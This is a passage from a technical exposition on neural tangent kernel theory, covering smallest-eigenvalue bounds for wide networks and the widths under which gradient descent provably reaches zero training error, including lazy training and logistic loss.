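Inputs that point in the same direction make K singular for bias-free ReLU networks at any width, because f(2x) = 2f(x). Opposite inputs cause trouble only in large numbers. Since max(t,0) − max(−t,0) = t, a network with one hidden layer satisfies

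$$f(x)-f(-x)=\Big(\sum_j v_jw_j\Big)\cdot x.$$

The right-hand side is linear in x. With more than d pairs of opposite inputs, the vectors x are linearly dependent, so the outputs have the same dependence whatever the weights are. *Generalization error of minimum weighted norm and kernel interpolation* (2020) uses such a set of inputs to prove that the kernel is not strictly positive definite on the sphere. A second hidden layer avoids this problem because the first layer's ReLU features have no negative coordinates, so they never point in opposite directions.

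Adding biases also removes the problem of parallel inputs, because a bias has the same effect as an extra input coordinate that always equals 1. If we rescale the extended inputs to length 1, they all lie on the same half of a sphere, where distinct inputs are never parallel. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) proves that the ReLU kernel is positive definite on such a half-sphere. In *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues extend the inputs this way to bound the smallest eigenvalue for ReLU networks with biases.

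### A test for more general conditions

Physics-informed neural networks learn to satisfy a differential equation and its boundary conditions at chosen points, so N is the number of conditions instead of the number of labels. *Checkable NTK Positivity and Finite-Width Gradient Descent for Scalar- and Vector-Valued PINNs* (Lyu, 2026) shows that, for networks with one hidden layer, biases and an analytic, non-polynomial activation, the limiting matrix is invertible exactly when the conditions are linearly independent.

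When the conditions concern values and derivatives at single points, we can test each point separately. We write the coefficients of each condition at a point as a row and compute the rank of these rows. For example, if three conditions at the same point prescribe u, u′ and u + u′, their rows are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). These three rows have rank 2, so K is singular however wide the network is. An ordinary label prescribes only the value of the function, so with one label per point we only need to check that the inputs are distinct.

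The test does not require a network and identifies the redundant conditions, but it does not estimate the smallest eigenvalue. In Lyu's experiments, the measured ranks matched the predictions.

### Two inputs at a small angle

The size of the smallest eigenvalue is easy to calculate for two unit vectors at an angle t and a bias-free ReLU network in which only the hidden weights train. The derivative of the ReLU is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise, so each entry of $K^\infty$ is the dot product of the inputs times the probability that a random unit is active on both. In the plane of the two inputs, a unit is active on one of them when its weight vector points into the half-plane around that input. The two half-planes overlap in an angle of π − t, so

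$$K^\infty=\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\cos t\,\dfrac{\pi-t}{2\pi}\\[2mm]\cos t\,\dfrac{\pi-t}{2\pi}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda_{\min}=\frac12-\cos t\,\frac{\pi-t}{2\pi}\quad\text{for } t\le\frac{\pi}{2}.$$

The smallest eigenvalue is 0.5 at a right angle, about 0.018 at t = 0.1 and about 0.0016 at t = 0.01. For small angles it is close to t/(2π), and its eigenvector is (1, −1), so opposite labels on neighbouring inputs are the hardest to fit. Beyond a right angle, the smallest eigenvalue never falls below about 0.41, and it returns to 0.5 for opposite inputs.

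The eigenvalue is proportional to t because a random unit has probability t/π of being active on exactly one of the inputs. At t = 0.01, a network with 100 units has a 73% chance of containing no such unit. K is still invertible in that case because the inputs differ, but its smallest eigenvalue is only about $t^2/4$, or 0.000025, which is 65 times smaller than the infinite-width value.

Training the output weights as well adds about $t^2/4$ to the limiting eigenvalue. At $t = 0.1$, the eigenvalue rises from 0.018 to 0.021. For smooth activations, the smallest eigenvalue for two close inputs is proportional to $t^2$ even when the hidden weights are trained, because every unit has nearly the same derivative at both inputs.

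The two-point calculation also gives an upper bound on the smallest eigenvalue for larger datasets, because the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most that of any 2-by-2 principal submatrix. The closest pair of inputs therefore gives such a bound for the whole training set.

### Lower bounds from the separation of the inputs

A lower bound has to exclude every combination of the N points at once. Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar (2024), in *Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data*, prove one for bias-free ReLU networks and unit inputs in at least three dimensions, without assuming that the inputs are random. They define the separation δ as the smallest value of $\|x_i-x_k\|$ or $\|x_i+x_k\|$ over all pairs, so nearly opposite inputs also count as close. For one sufficiently wide hidden layer with every weight trained, they show that, up to constants,

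$$\delta^2\left(1+\frac{d\log(1/\delta)}{\log d}\right)^{-3}\ \lesssim\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\ \lesssim\ \min_{i\ne k}\|x_i-x_k\|.$$

Ignoring constants, the lower bound is about $7.5\times10^{-6}$ for d = 10 and δ = 0.1. The upper bound is linear in the distance, as in the two-point example, and the true order for arbitrary data lies between the two bounds.

Their proof assigns a coefficient $u_i$ to each training point. For every direction w, it sums the coefficients of the points in the hemisphere around w, where a unit with weight vector w is active. The average square of this sum over all directions is $u^\top\dot Gu$, where $\dot G$ is the limiting Gram matrix of the activation derivatives. When w turns and a point enters the hemisphere, the sum jumps by that point's coefficient, so it cannot be close to zero in every direction. Karhadkar and colleagues use spherical harmonics, the analogue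 of sines and cosines on a sphere, to turn this into a bound.

For N random points spread uniformly over the sphere, their theorem gives

$$N^{-4/(d-1)}\ \lesssim\ \lambda_{\min}(K)\ \lesssim\ N^{-2/(d-1)},$$

up to constants and logarithms. For 50,000 points in 10 dimensions, these values are 0.008 and 0.09. In three dimensions they fall to $4\times10^{-10}$ and $2\times10^{-5}$. In 3,072 dimensions both are about 1, because random points in so many dimensions are all far apart. The smallest eigenvalue stays of constant order, up to logarithms, exactly when d grows at least in proportion to log N.

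Their extension to deeper networks requires layers that do not get wider toward the output. The lower bound then falls to about $\delta^4/d^3$.

### Activations with and without a kink

Panigrahi and colleagues compare activations in networks with one hidden layer where only the hidden weights are trained. The inputs have length 1, and δ is now the smallest distance from any input to the line through the origin and another input. For the ReLU, they prove that the smallest eigenvalue is at least of order $\delta^{1.5}$, up to logarithms. This bound depends better on the separation than Karhadkar and colleagues' bound and does not contain d, but it requires a width of at least about $N^4/\delta^3$. For activations such as the ELU, whose second derivative jumps, their lower bound is about $\delta^3/N^8$.

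Smooth activations can do much worse on low-dimensional data. If the inputs span only d′ dimensions, with d′ at most of order $(\log N)^{0.75}$, the smallest eigenvalue for tanh is at most

$$\exp\!\big(-c\,N^{1/(2d')}\big)$$

for some constant c. The bound also applies to all but about N/d′ of the other eigenvalues, so most of them are tiny. Polynomials explain why. With a polynomial activation, J has low rank on low-dimensional data, however many units there are. The derivative of tanh is so smooth that a polynomial of degree p approximates it with an error of about $e^{-\sqrt p}$ on normally distributed inputs. Some combinations of the training points cancel the polynomial part exactly and leave only this error. The derivative of the ReLU jumps at zero, and its Hermite coefficients shrink only like $p^{-0.75}$, so no polynomial of moderate degree comes close to it.

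Panigrahi and colleagues trained networks with a million hidden units to fit random labels on 10 or 50 points, evenly spaced on a circle embedded in 10 dimensions. The ReLU network reached zero error much faster than the others, and the ELU network was faster than those with tanh or swish. The eigenvalues at the start of training were larger for ReLU and ELU, as the theory predicts.

These results do not show that tanh is a poor choice for images. Panigrahi and colleagues found that 10,000 CIFAR-10 images varied in far more than log N dimensions and, after preprocessing, had a separation of at least 0.1. They also prove that the smallest eigenvalue for tanh is at least a power of δ/N if the data has a little random noise and spans a number of dimensions that grows like a power of N.

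Depth also helps make the Gram matrix invertible. In a random tanh network of suitable scale, the lengths of the feature vectors stay about the same from layer to layer, while the dot products between different points shrink. After about log(1/δ) layers, the diagonal of the Gram matrix dominates, and the smallest eigenvalue is at least $e^{-c\sqrt{\log N}}$ for some constant c. This bound shrinks more slowly than any positive power of 1/N.

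For infinitely wide ReLU networks with inputs on the unit sphere, *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) finds that every off-diagonal entry of the normalised NTK matrix tends to 1/4 as the depth L grows, with an error of order 1/L. A matrix with ones on the diagonal and 1/4 everywhere else has smallest eigenvalue 3/4, whatever N is. Two inputs at a small angle t need on the order of 1/t layers before their entry gets close to 1/4.

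### From the limit to a finite network

For smooth activations and generic data, Madden and Thrampoulidis's rank theorem shows that K is invertible at almost all weights once md ≥ N, but it doesn't bound the smallest eigenvalue. The simplest way to get a bound is to compare K with its infinite-width limit, whose smallest eigenvalue is $\lambda$. If every entry of K is within ε of the limit, the eigenvalues differ by at most Nε, so K's smallest eigenvalue is at least $\lambda/2$ when ε is at most $\lambda/(2N)$. An average over m random units has an error of about $1/\sqrt m$, so this argument requires a width of order $N^2/\lambda^2$. For CIFAR-10 and a λ that does not shrink with N, that is about 2.5 billion units.

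Deeper networks need even wider layers, because errors in one layer carry over to the next. In *Tight Bounds on the Smallest Eigenvalue of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Nguyen, Mondelli and Montufar (2021) calculate that a published convergence rate for deep ReLU networks leads to a width of order $N^4$ in every layer. They add that a better rate might reduce this to $N^2$.

These widths are too large because the argument allows all $N^2$ errors to combine in the worst possible direction. The errors come from random units and mostly cancel, so it is better to bound the smallest eigenvalue directly. In a bias-free network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the hidden-weight part of K is

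$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m v_j^2\,D_jXX^\top D_j,$$

where X is the matrix of inputs and $D_j$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every training point on which unit j is active. If the output weights are 1 or −1, the largest eigenvalue of each matrix in this average is at most $\|X\|^2$, the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$. The matrix version of the Chernoff bound then shows that a width of order $(\|X\|^2/\lambda)\log N$ is enough, and Karhadkar and colleagues use a condition of this form for normally distributed weights. For unit inputs, $\|X\|^2$ is never more than N. For points spread evenly over the sphere it is about $(1+\sqrt{N/d})^2$, which is only 25 for 50,000 points in 3,072 dimensions.

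### How few units are enough

Nguyen and colleagues prove that one wide layer is enough to make the kernel matrix K of a deep ReLU network invertible. This can be any hidden layer, and it needs about N units, up to logarithmic factors. The widths of the other layers need to grow only like a power of log N. They assume an input dimension that grows at least as fast as log N and random inputs from a distribution under which smooth functions stay close to their mean, as in the law of robustness. Their proof bounds the smallest eigenvalue of the wide layer's feature Gram matrix, then applies Schur's inequality to the corresponding term in the sum over layers. With the usual scaling of the initial weights, their lower and upper bounds on the smallest eigenvalue of K differ only by a constant factor.

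Their condition includes a logarithmic factor of at least $(\log N)^2$, which is about 117 for the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, so the wide layer needs nearly six million units even if we ignore constant factors.

*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for deep, bias-free networks with equal layer widths and a smooth activation. Let $\lambda_1$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the first layer's limiting feature Gram matrix. The result requires a width of at least about $N/\lambda_1$, up to logarithms, and the smallest eigenvalue of K is then at least of order $m\lambda_1$ when the network has no extra output scaling. It assumes that the inputs have equal length and that $\lambda_1$ is positive, but not that the inputs are random. The probability of failure is exponentially small in the width,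 which improves on an earlier bound by Banerjee and co-authors. The paper's analysis of noisy training depends on this improvement.

All of these proofs for deep networks rely on the features of a single layer, so they need at least about N units. Montanari and Zhong (2022) avoided this for one hidden layer by using the neural tangent features. They need md to exceed N only by logarithmic factors, so the number of parameters is close to the minimum. According to Karhadkar and colleagues, Montanari and Zhong's theorem assumes that the inputs are uniform on the sphere and that d is at least of order √N. For such inputs, Karhadkar and colleagues prove a theorem with the same condition on md, up to logarithmic factors, that requires d to be only at least of order log N.

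*Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* describes what happens close to the minimum. Let N, md and d² grow in proportion, with γ = N/(md) below 1, and suppose that the input coordinates are independent and the output weights are 1 or −1. The feature part of K has a rank of only about √N and hardly affects the overall distribution. When the outputs are scaled so that the diagonal entries of K stay of order one, the formula implies that nearly all eigenvalues are at least

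$$\beta^2\,(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2,$$

where β² measures how far σ′ is from a straight line. With four times as many hidden weights as training points, the factor $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ is 0.25. It falls to 0.01 when N reaches 81% of md. A few eigenvalues could still be smaller, because the theorem describes the distribution as a whole and not its smallest member.

Bombari and colleagues extend the minimum parameter count to deep networks. If the last two hidden layers have widths $m_{L-1}$ and $m_L$, the product $m_{L-1}m_L$ has to exceed N by logarithmic factors, and then

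$$\lambda_{\min}(K)\ \gtrsim\ m_{L-1}m_L$$

with high probability. Two layers of about √N units are therefore enough. The theorem covers smooth activations and random inputs similar to those of Nguyen and colleagues. Each layer can be wider than the one before it only by a constant factor, so the input dimension must also be at least of order √N. The largest logarithmic factor is $(\log N)^8$, which is about 190 million for N = 50,000. The theorem therefore describes how the required width grows with N but does not give a practical size for CIFAR-10.

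The table leaves out all constants and logarithms. It gives the width that keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero for 50,000 random inputs.

| Argument | Layers that must be wide | Width for d = 3,072 | Width for d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-by-entry comparison with a fixed limiting eigenvalue | The only hidden layer | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Features of one layer (Nguyen and colleagues) | Any one hidden layer | 50,000 | 50,000 |
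| Neural tangent features, uniform inputs (Karhadkar and colleagues) | The only hidden layer | 17 | 610,000 |
| Products of features and derivatives (Bombari and colleagues) | The last two hidden layers | 224 each | Not covered |

The width in the third row is larger in 10 dimensions partly because the inputs are closer together, and the theorem allows a smaller eigenvalue when inputs are closer.

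### How the proof for narrow layers works

Bombari and colleagues keep only the term of K that comes from the weights between the last two hidden layers. Row i of the corresponding Jacobian contains all products of an entry of $p_i$ with an entry of $q_i$, where $p_i$ is the feature vector of layer L−1 and $q_i$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weighted sums entering layer L. For fixed weights, the rows are statistically independent because the training inputs are. They can therefore use the randomness of the data in their proof, whereas the infinite-width argument averages over random units.

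Independent rows with mean zero are nearly orthogonal when they have many more entries than there are rows, and the smallest eigenvalue of their Gram matrix is then close to the typical squared length of a row. But these rows do not have mean zero. With sigmoid units, for example, all features are positive, so the rows share a large common component. Bombari and colleagues remove it in three steps:

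1. They subtract the mean over the data from the feature vectors $p_i$.
2. They subtract the mean from the activation derivatives that make up $q_i$.
3. They subtract the mean of the resulting products, because $p_i$ and $q_i$ depend on the same input and their product can have a nonzero mean even when each factor has mean zero.

Centring can raise the smallest eigenvalue, so a bound for the centred matrix does not automatically hold for the original one. The proof shows that the errors from centring grow more slowly than this eigenvalue. After centring, each row has a squared length of order $m_{L-1}m_L$, and its projections onto fixed directions rarely take large values. A theorem about matrices with independent rows of this kind then gives the lower bound.

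They checked the growth rate in a simulation with two hidden layers of sigmoid units, normally distributed inputs and $d=m_1=m_2$. For three values of N, the smallest eigenvalue, averaged over ten random networks, grew linearly with $d^2$, as the theorem predicts.

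## From an invertible matrix to gradient descent that reaches zero error

If K is invertible at the random starting weights, gradient descent is guaranteed to reduce the error at first, but K changes as the weights move. Convergence proofs therefore have to show that K stays well conditioned until the error reaches zero. If only the output weights are trained, this holds automatically because K does not change.

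### Training only the output weights

With the hidden layer frozen, the outputs are $Hv$, and the squared error $\tfrac12\|Hv-y\|^2$ is a convex function of v. A gradient step of size η changes the vector of errors $e=f-y$ to

$$e_{t+1}=(I-\eta HH^\top)\,e_t .$$

With a step size of $1/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $HH^\top$, each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by $1-\lambda/\lambda_{\max}$. If H has rank N, every eigenvalue is positive and all errors go to zero. Rank N is the only condition needed, and it requires at least N units. With fewer units, gradient descent still converges to the best least-squares fit, but that fit generally leaves some error.

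The guarantee does not mean that gradient descent is fast in practice. Reducing the error a thousandfold can take about $7\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ steps. For the evenly spaced inputs in the triangular construction, the largest eigenvalue grows like $N^4$ and the smallest stays near 1/16, so 50,000 points can require roughly $6\times10^{19}$ steps.

The output weights converge to the exact fit closest to their starting values, and they move a distance of at most $\|e_0\|/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. Because H never changes, this bound depends on the starting point only through the initial error $e_0$.

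Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) warn in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that under some scalings, training every layer together is equivalent to training only the last one. They freeze the output layer and train the hidden layers so that their theorem does not reduce to that convex problem.

### When the hidden weights move

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, also freeze the output weights. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases,

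$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\max(w_j\cdot x,\,0),$$

where each $v_j$ is 1 or −1 and each $w_j$ starts as a standard normal vector. The inputs have length 1, no two of them are parallel, and the labels are bounded. The proof is simplest for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The errors then satisfy

$$\frac{d}{dt}(y-f)=-K(t)\,(y-f),\qquad K_{ik}(t)=\frac{x_i\cdot x_k}{m}\times\big(\text{number of units active on both }x_i\text{ and }x_k\big).$$

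K depends on the weights only through which units are active on which training points, so it changes only when a unit switches on or off at one of those points. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width limit of K. If the width is of order $N^2/\lambda^2$, up to a logarithmic factor, the smallest eigenvalue of K at initialization is at least ¾λ with high probability.

Suppose first that the smallest eigenvalue has stayed above λ/2 up to time t. Then

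$$\frac{d}{dt}\|y-f\|^2=-2(y-f)^\top K(y-f)\le-\lambda\|y-f\|^2,$$

so the error $\|y-f\|$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t/2}$.

Fast decay limits how far each unit can move. The factor $1/\sqrt m$ in the network also appears in the gradient, so $w_j$ moves at a speed of at most $\sqrt{N/m}\,\|y-f\|$. Adding this up over the whole of training gives

$$\|w_j(t)-w_j(0)\|\ \le\ \frac2\lambda\sqrt{\frac Nm}\;\|y-f(0)\|\ \sim\ \frac{N}{\lambda\sqrt m},$$

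because the N initial errors are each of order one, which makes $\|y-f(0)\|$ of order $\sqrt N$. The network can still change its outputs by the required amount. If m units each move by about $1/\sqrt m$ and each contributes to the output with weight $1/\sqrt m$, their combined effect is of order one.

Small movements, in turn, keep K close to its starting value. If $w_j$ moves by at most R, the unit can switch at $x_i$ only if $w_j\cdot x_i$ started within R of zero. The starting value of $w_j\cdot x_i$ has a standard normal distribution, so this happens with probability at most about 0.8R. Each entry of K involves two training points, so it changes by at most 1.6R on average. Du and colleagues sum the changes over all $N^2$ entries to show that the smallest eigenvalue falls by at most a constant times $N^2R$. It stays above λ/2 if R is at most a small constant times $\lambda/N^2$.

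The argument looks circular, since the decay depends on the eigenvalue, the movement on the decay and the eigenvalue on the movement. To close it, consider the first moment at which some unit has moved a distance R. Until then the eigenvalue is above λ/2, so the movement bound applies. If this bound is smaller than R, the unit cannot have moved that far, so no such moment exists. The network therefore converges to zero error if

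$$\frac{N}{\lambda\sqrt m}\ \lesssim\ \frac{\lambda}{N^2},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{N^6}{\lambda^4}.$$

The same width is enough for gradient descent with a step size $\eta$ of order $\lambda/N^2$. Each step multiplies the bound on the squared error by $1-\eta\lambda/2$, so reducing the bound by a fixed percentage takes on the order of $N^2/\lambda^2$ steps. Training the output weights too increases the required width by only a logarithmic factor.

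Du and colleagues tested the mechanism on 1,000 random points in 1,000 dimensions with random labels. Wider networks converged faster, a smaller share of their units switched, and the largest distance any unit moved was smaller.

### How loose the bound is

For two unit inputs at an angle of 0.1, λ is about 0.018 and $N^6/\lambda^4$ is about $6\times10^8$. Two hidden units, one with each output sign, could fit any labels on these two points. The figure of $6\times10^8$ leaves out the constants and the theorem's factor of $1/p^3$, where p is the failure probability, so guaranteeing success in 99% of runs multiplies the width by a million. For 50,000 training points, the bound is at least $2.5\times10^{29}$ units, because λ cannot exceed ½, the value of the Gram matrix's diagonal entries.

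Part of this excess is easy to remove. In a wide network, with high probability, the fraction of units that could switch is close to its average of 0.8R at all N training points at once. Every entry of K then changes by at most about 1.6R, so the change in K, an N-by-N matrix, has norm at most about 1.6NR. The factor $N^2$ in the stability step therefore becomes N, and repeating the calculation gives a width of order $N^4/\lambda^4$.

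The factor $1/\lambda^4$ is harder to avoid if K has to stay nearly fixed. In the two-point example, only about 3% of the units are active on exactly one of the inputs, and the network separates the points mainly through these units. Their weighted sums on both inputs start within about 0.1 of zero. To fit the labels 1 and −1 with K held fixed, each of these units has to move by about $1/(\lambda\sqrt m)$, or $55/\sqrt m$. Many of them would therefore switch unless the network had well over a million units. Training may still succeed if they switch, but this proof no longer applies.

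### Deeper networks and smaller widths

Later proofs also compare how far the weights travel during training with how far they can move before the gradient might become too small. They show either that the weights travel less far or that the gradient stays large enough over a longer distance.

Zou and Gu (2019) report in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* that Oymak and Soltanolkotabi reduced the required width for one hidden layer to $N\|X\|^6/\lambda^4$. When $\|X\|^2$, the largest eigenvalue of $XX^\top$, is close to its maximum of $N$, this is again $N^4/\lambda^4$. For 50,000 evenly spread points in 3,072 dimensions, $N\|X\|^6$ is about $8\times10^8$, compared with $1.6\times10^{28}$ for $N^6$.

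In a deep network, a small change in an early layer can grow as it passes through the later ones, and simple bounds on this growth are exponential in the depth. A second 2018 paper by Du and other co-authors therefore requires a width of order $2^{O(L)}N^4/\lambda^4$ for L hidden layers with smooth activations, where λ now belongs to a matrix defined layer by layer.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid the exponential factor for ReLU networks. They show that if the weights stay near their random starting values, signals keep roughly the same size in both directions through the network and only a small fraction of units switch. With one output, this gives

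$$\|\nabla\text{loss}\|^2\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\delta\, m}{N^2}\times\text{loss}$$

throughout a region around the start, where δ is the separation of the inputs. The region therefore contains no critical points except exact fits.

A large gradient does not guarantee that a gradient step lowers the loss. For a smooth function, the error in the linear prediction of the change in loss is proportional to the square of the step length, so short enough steps lower the loss. The ReLU's kink adds an error proportional to the step length, and shortening the step does not reduce this error relative to the predicted decrease. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that this error matters less as the width grows.

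They require a width polynomial in N, L and 1/δ, without optimising the powers. Zou and Gu give this width as $N^{24}L^{12}/\delta^8$ and reduce it to $N^8L^{12}/\delta^4$ with two changes to the proof.

Zou and Gu strengthen the lower bound on the gradient by counting more units in the last hidden layer. A unit is near training point i's boundary when its weights are nearly orthogonal to that point's features. A slight change to these weights switches the unit on or off at point i while leaving it unchanged at the other points. The unit's gradient cannot be small in both cases, so it is large with probability at least one half. The earlier proof counted only the units near one training point's boundary, while Zou and Gu count those near any of the N boundaries, which improves the bound by a factor of about N.

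The other change shortens the estimated path. Write ℓ for the loss and suppose that $\|\nabla\ell\|\ge c\sqrt\ell$. Under gradient flow, the weights move at speed $\|\nabla\ell\|$, and $\sqrt\ell$ falls at the rate

$$\frac{\|\nabla\ell\|^2}{2\sqrt\ell}\ \ge\ \frac c2\,\|\nabla\ell\|.$$

Therefore $\sqrt\ell$ falls by at least c/2 per unit of distance traveled, so the whole path is no longer than $2\sqrt{\ell(0)}/c$. The earlier proof summed an upper bound on the gradient over all steps, which gives a much larger bound on the path length because it doesn't account for the loss falling faster when the gradient is large.

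For 50,000 points, these improvements lower the factor that depends on N from about $6\times10^{112}$ to $4\times10^{37}$, still far beyond any real network. For stochastic gradient descent with B points per step, Zou and Gu need $N^{17}L^{12}/(B^4\delta^8)$, because the steps have to be smaller and the weights may move farther.

Zou and Gu conclude that their width is also the smallest for one hidden layer, but this comparison is less certain. To convert the earlier results from λ to δ, they use the worst-case bound $\lambda\ge\delta/(100N^2)$. For two points at an angle of 0.1, this bound is 0.00025, about 1/70 of the true λ. With Panigrahi and colleagues' bound of order $\delta^{1.5}$, Du and colleagues' width becomes about $N^6/\delta^6$, which is smaller than Zou and Gu's $N^8/\delta^4$ whenever δ is greater than 1/N.

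The network can be much narrower when the argument for frozen features still applies. K is at least as large as the feature Gram matrix $HH^\top$ of the last hidden layer. If the smallest singular value of H starts at s and H changes by less than s/2 in norm, the smallest eigenvalue of $HH^\top$ stays above $s^2/4$ throughout training. One layer of about N units can be enough. *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (Jakhmola, 2025) lists a 2020 theorem of this type by Nguyen and Mondelli for deep networks with smooth activations. That theorem uses the features of the first hidden layer, and a 2021 proof by Nguyen uses those of the last.

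Bombari and colleagues use fewer than N units per layer by relying on their eigenvalue bound for the weights between the last two hidden layers. To keep the weights close to their initial values, they mirror the last hidden layer, as Zhang and colleagues do, so that the network initially outputs zero, and they multiply the variance of the initial output weights by $\gamma=d^3N^2$.

Larger output weights increase the Jacobian with respect to the hidden weights by a factor of $\sqrt\gamma$, so the hidden weights need to move only $1/\sqrt\gamma$ times as far to produce the same change in the outputs. For CIFAR-10, $\sqrt\gamma$ is about 8.5 billion, so the theorem does not describe a network that would be trained in practice. The larger Jacobian also means that the step size has to shrink in proportion to $1/\gamma$. With the largest step that the theorem allows and all widths of the same order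 as $d$, reducing the loss by a constant factor requires on the order of $N$ steps.

Bombari and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on random data, using ReLU units, ordinary starting weights and Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. The final loss dropped from about 1 to 0 once the widths reached the order of √N. The large output weights may therefore be needed only for the proof.

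The table gives widths that guarantee convergence to zero squared error with one output, up to constants and logarithms.

| Result | Network | Width | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU | $N^6/\lambda^4$ | Unit inputs, no two parallel |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, as reported by Zou and Gu | One hidden layer, ReLU | $N\lVert X\rVert^6/\lambda^4$ | Unit inputs, λ positive |
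| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, with powers from Zou and Gu | L hidden layers, ReLU | $N^{24}L^{12}/\delta^8$ in every layer | Unit inputs with separation δ |
| Zou and Gu | L hidden layers, ReLU | $N^8L^{12}/\delta^4$ in every layer | Unit inputs with separation δ |
| Nguyen and Mondelli, as reported by Jakhmola | Deep, smooth activation | N in the first hidden layer | Almost any inputs |
| Bombari and colleagues | Deep, smooth activation | √N in each of the last two hidden layers | Random inputs with d at least of order √N, very large initial output weights |

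### The objection that lazy training learns no features

In all of these proofs, the weights stay near their starting values. In Du and colleagues' theorem, no unit's weight vector moves farther than about $\lambda/N^2$. For 50,000 points that is at most $2\times10^{-10}$, while a random weight vector in 3,072 dimensions has a length of about 55, so training leaves the hidden layer practically unchanged.

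With K fixed, we can write down the trained network's output on a new input x:

$$f(x)\approx f_0(x)+k(x)^\top K^{-1}(y-f_0),$$

where $f_0$ is the network at the start and k(x) lists the kernel's values between x and the training points. The kernel depends on the random weights but not on the labels. Suppose that the label depends on only one of a picture's 3,072 numbers. Useful training would make the hidden units respond mainly to that number. In the lazy limit, the kernel for normally distributed weights treats all directions in input space alike, both before and after training. Wang therefore objects that lazy networks learn no meaningful features.

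Allen-Zhu and colleagues answer part of this objection. Their theorem lets the weights move a distance that is small compared with a whole weight matrix but large compared with a single weight, which starts at about $1/\sqrt m$. Moving that far is enough to change the outputs completely. They acknowledge that training in practice often moves the weights farther. In their plots of the loss around the training path of image networks on CIFAR-10, the gradient stayed large and following it still lowered the loss.

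These plots suggest that the theorem's conclusion holds in cases its proof does not cover, but they do not show why, or whether the features improved. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also point to their own later theorems on three-layer networks outside the lazy regime. One of these, for networks with shortcut connections, gives a guarantee that no kernel method can match.

Lazy training depends on more than width. Bombari and colleagues get it in relatively narrow networks by choosing the scale of the output weights, and a wide network with a different scaling or a larger step size may leave the lazy regime. The convergence theorems give sufficient conditions for reaching zero error, but they do not show that the networks people train reach it because of lazy training.

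### Why the loss function matters

With squared error, the outputs have finite targets, so training can end after a short move. Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. For two classes with labels 1 and −1, this is the logistic loss

$$\sum_{i=1}^N\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big),$$

which is positive for all finite outputs. Driving it to zero requires infinite outputs and therefore unbounded weights.

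*Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* uses this to show that K cannot stay near its infinite-width limit when a ReLU network trains indefinitely. If it did, its smallest eigenvalue would stay above a positive constant, which would force the loss to zero and the outputs to infinity. The weights would then grow without limit, and so would K, contradicting the assumption. By the theorem, at any finite width, some entry of K eventually differs from its limit by at least $\lambda/(2N^2)$.

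This difference is very small for large N, so the theorem rules out exact convergence to the limit but doesn't show that K changes much. The experiments show a much larger effect. The kernel kept growing in a network of width 2,000 trained on six points and in one of width 500 that learned to tell odd from even handwritten digits. No one has yet proved whether it grows without bound.

Correct classification, however, needs only a finite amount of training. Once the total logistic loss is below log 2, so is every term, and every output therefore has the correct sign. The kernel of a wide network can still be close to its starting value at that point. Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that the network in this case reaches 100% training accuracy after a number of steps polynomial in N, L and 1/δ.

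Logistic loss can require much less width than squared error. In *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) assume that the network's linear approximation can separate the two classes with a margin γ, meaning that some unit-length change in the weights moves every output toward its correct sign by at least γ. For L hidden layers, their result requires a width of about $L^{16}/\gamma^8$, up to logarithmic factors. This width grows only logarithmically with the number of training points, as in an earlier result by Ji and Telgarsky for one hidden layer.

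The proof compares the weights $W_t$ at step t with a fixed reference setting $\bar W$ and does not use the smallest eigenvalue of K. Each step satisfies

$$\|W_{t+1}-\bar W\|^2\le\|W_t-\bar W\|^2-\eta\,\text{loss}(W_t)+3\eta\,\text{loss}(\bar W),$$

where the loss is now an average over the training points. While the current loss is more than three times the reference loss, the weights move closer to $\bar W$. Adding up the steps shows that the loss must become small within a limited time. If the margin is γ, a move of length about $\log(T)/\gamma$ along u is enough to reduce the average loss to about 1/T, so a good reference setting exists at that distance from the start. The required width grows with the fourth power of the squared distance, which gives $1/\gamma^8$.

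The saving depends on how easy the labels are to fit. For any unit vector u, the smallest of the numbers $y_i(Ju)_i$ is no larger than their average, which is at most $\|J^\top y\|/N$. In Du and colleagues' network with random labels, $\|J^\top y\|^2=y^\top Ky$ averages to the trace of K, which is about N/2. The margin γ is therefore typically at most about $1/\sqrt{2N}$, so $1/\gamma^8$ is at least about $(2N)^4$, or $10^{20}$ hidden units for 50,000 randomly labelled points.

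In the other direction, solving $Ju=y$ gives a margin of at least $\sqrt{\lambda/N}$ for any labels, so $1/\gamma^8$ is at most $N^4/\lambda^4$. This bound matches the width we found above for squared error with the sharper count of switching units. So a nearly constant width is possible when the classes have a clear pattern, but the bound does not guarantee it for memorising arbitrary labels.

### Convergence far from the starting point

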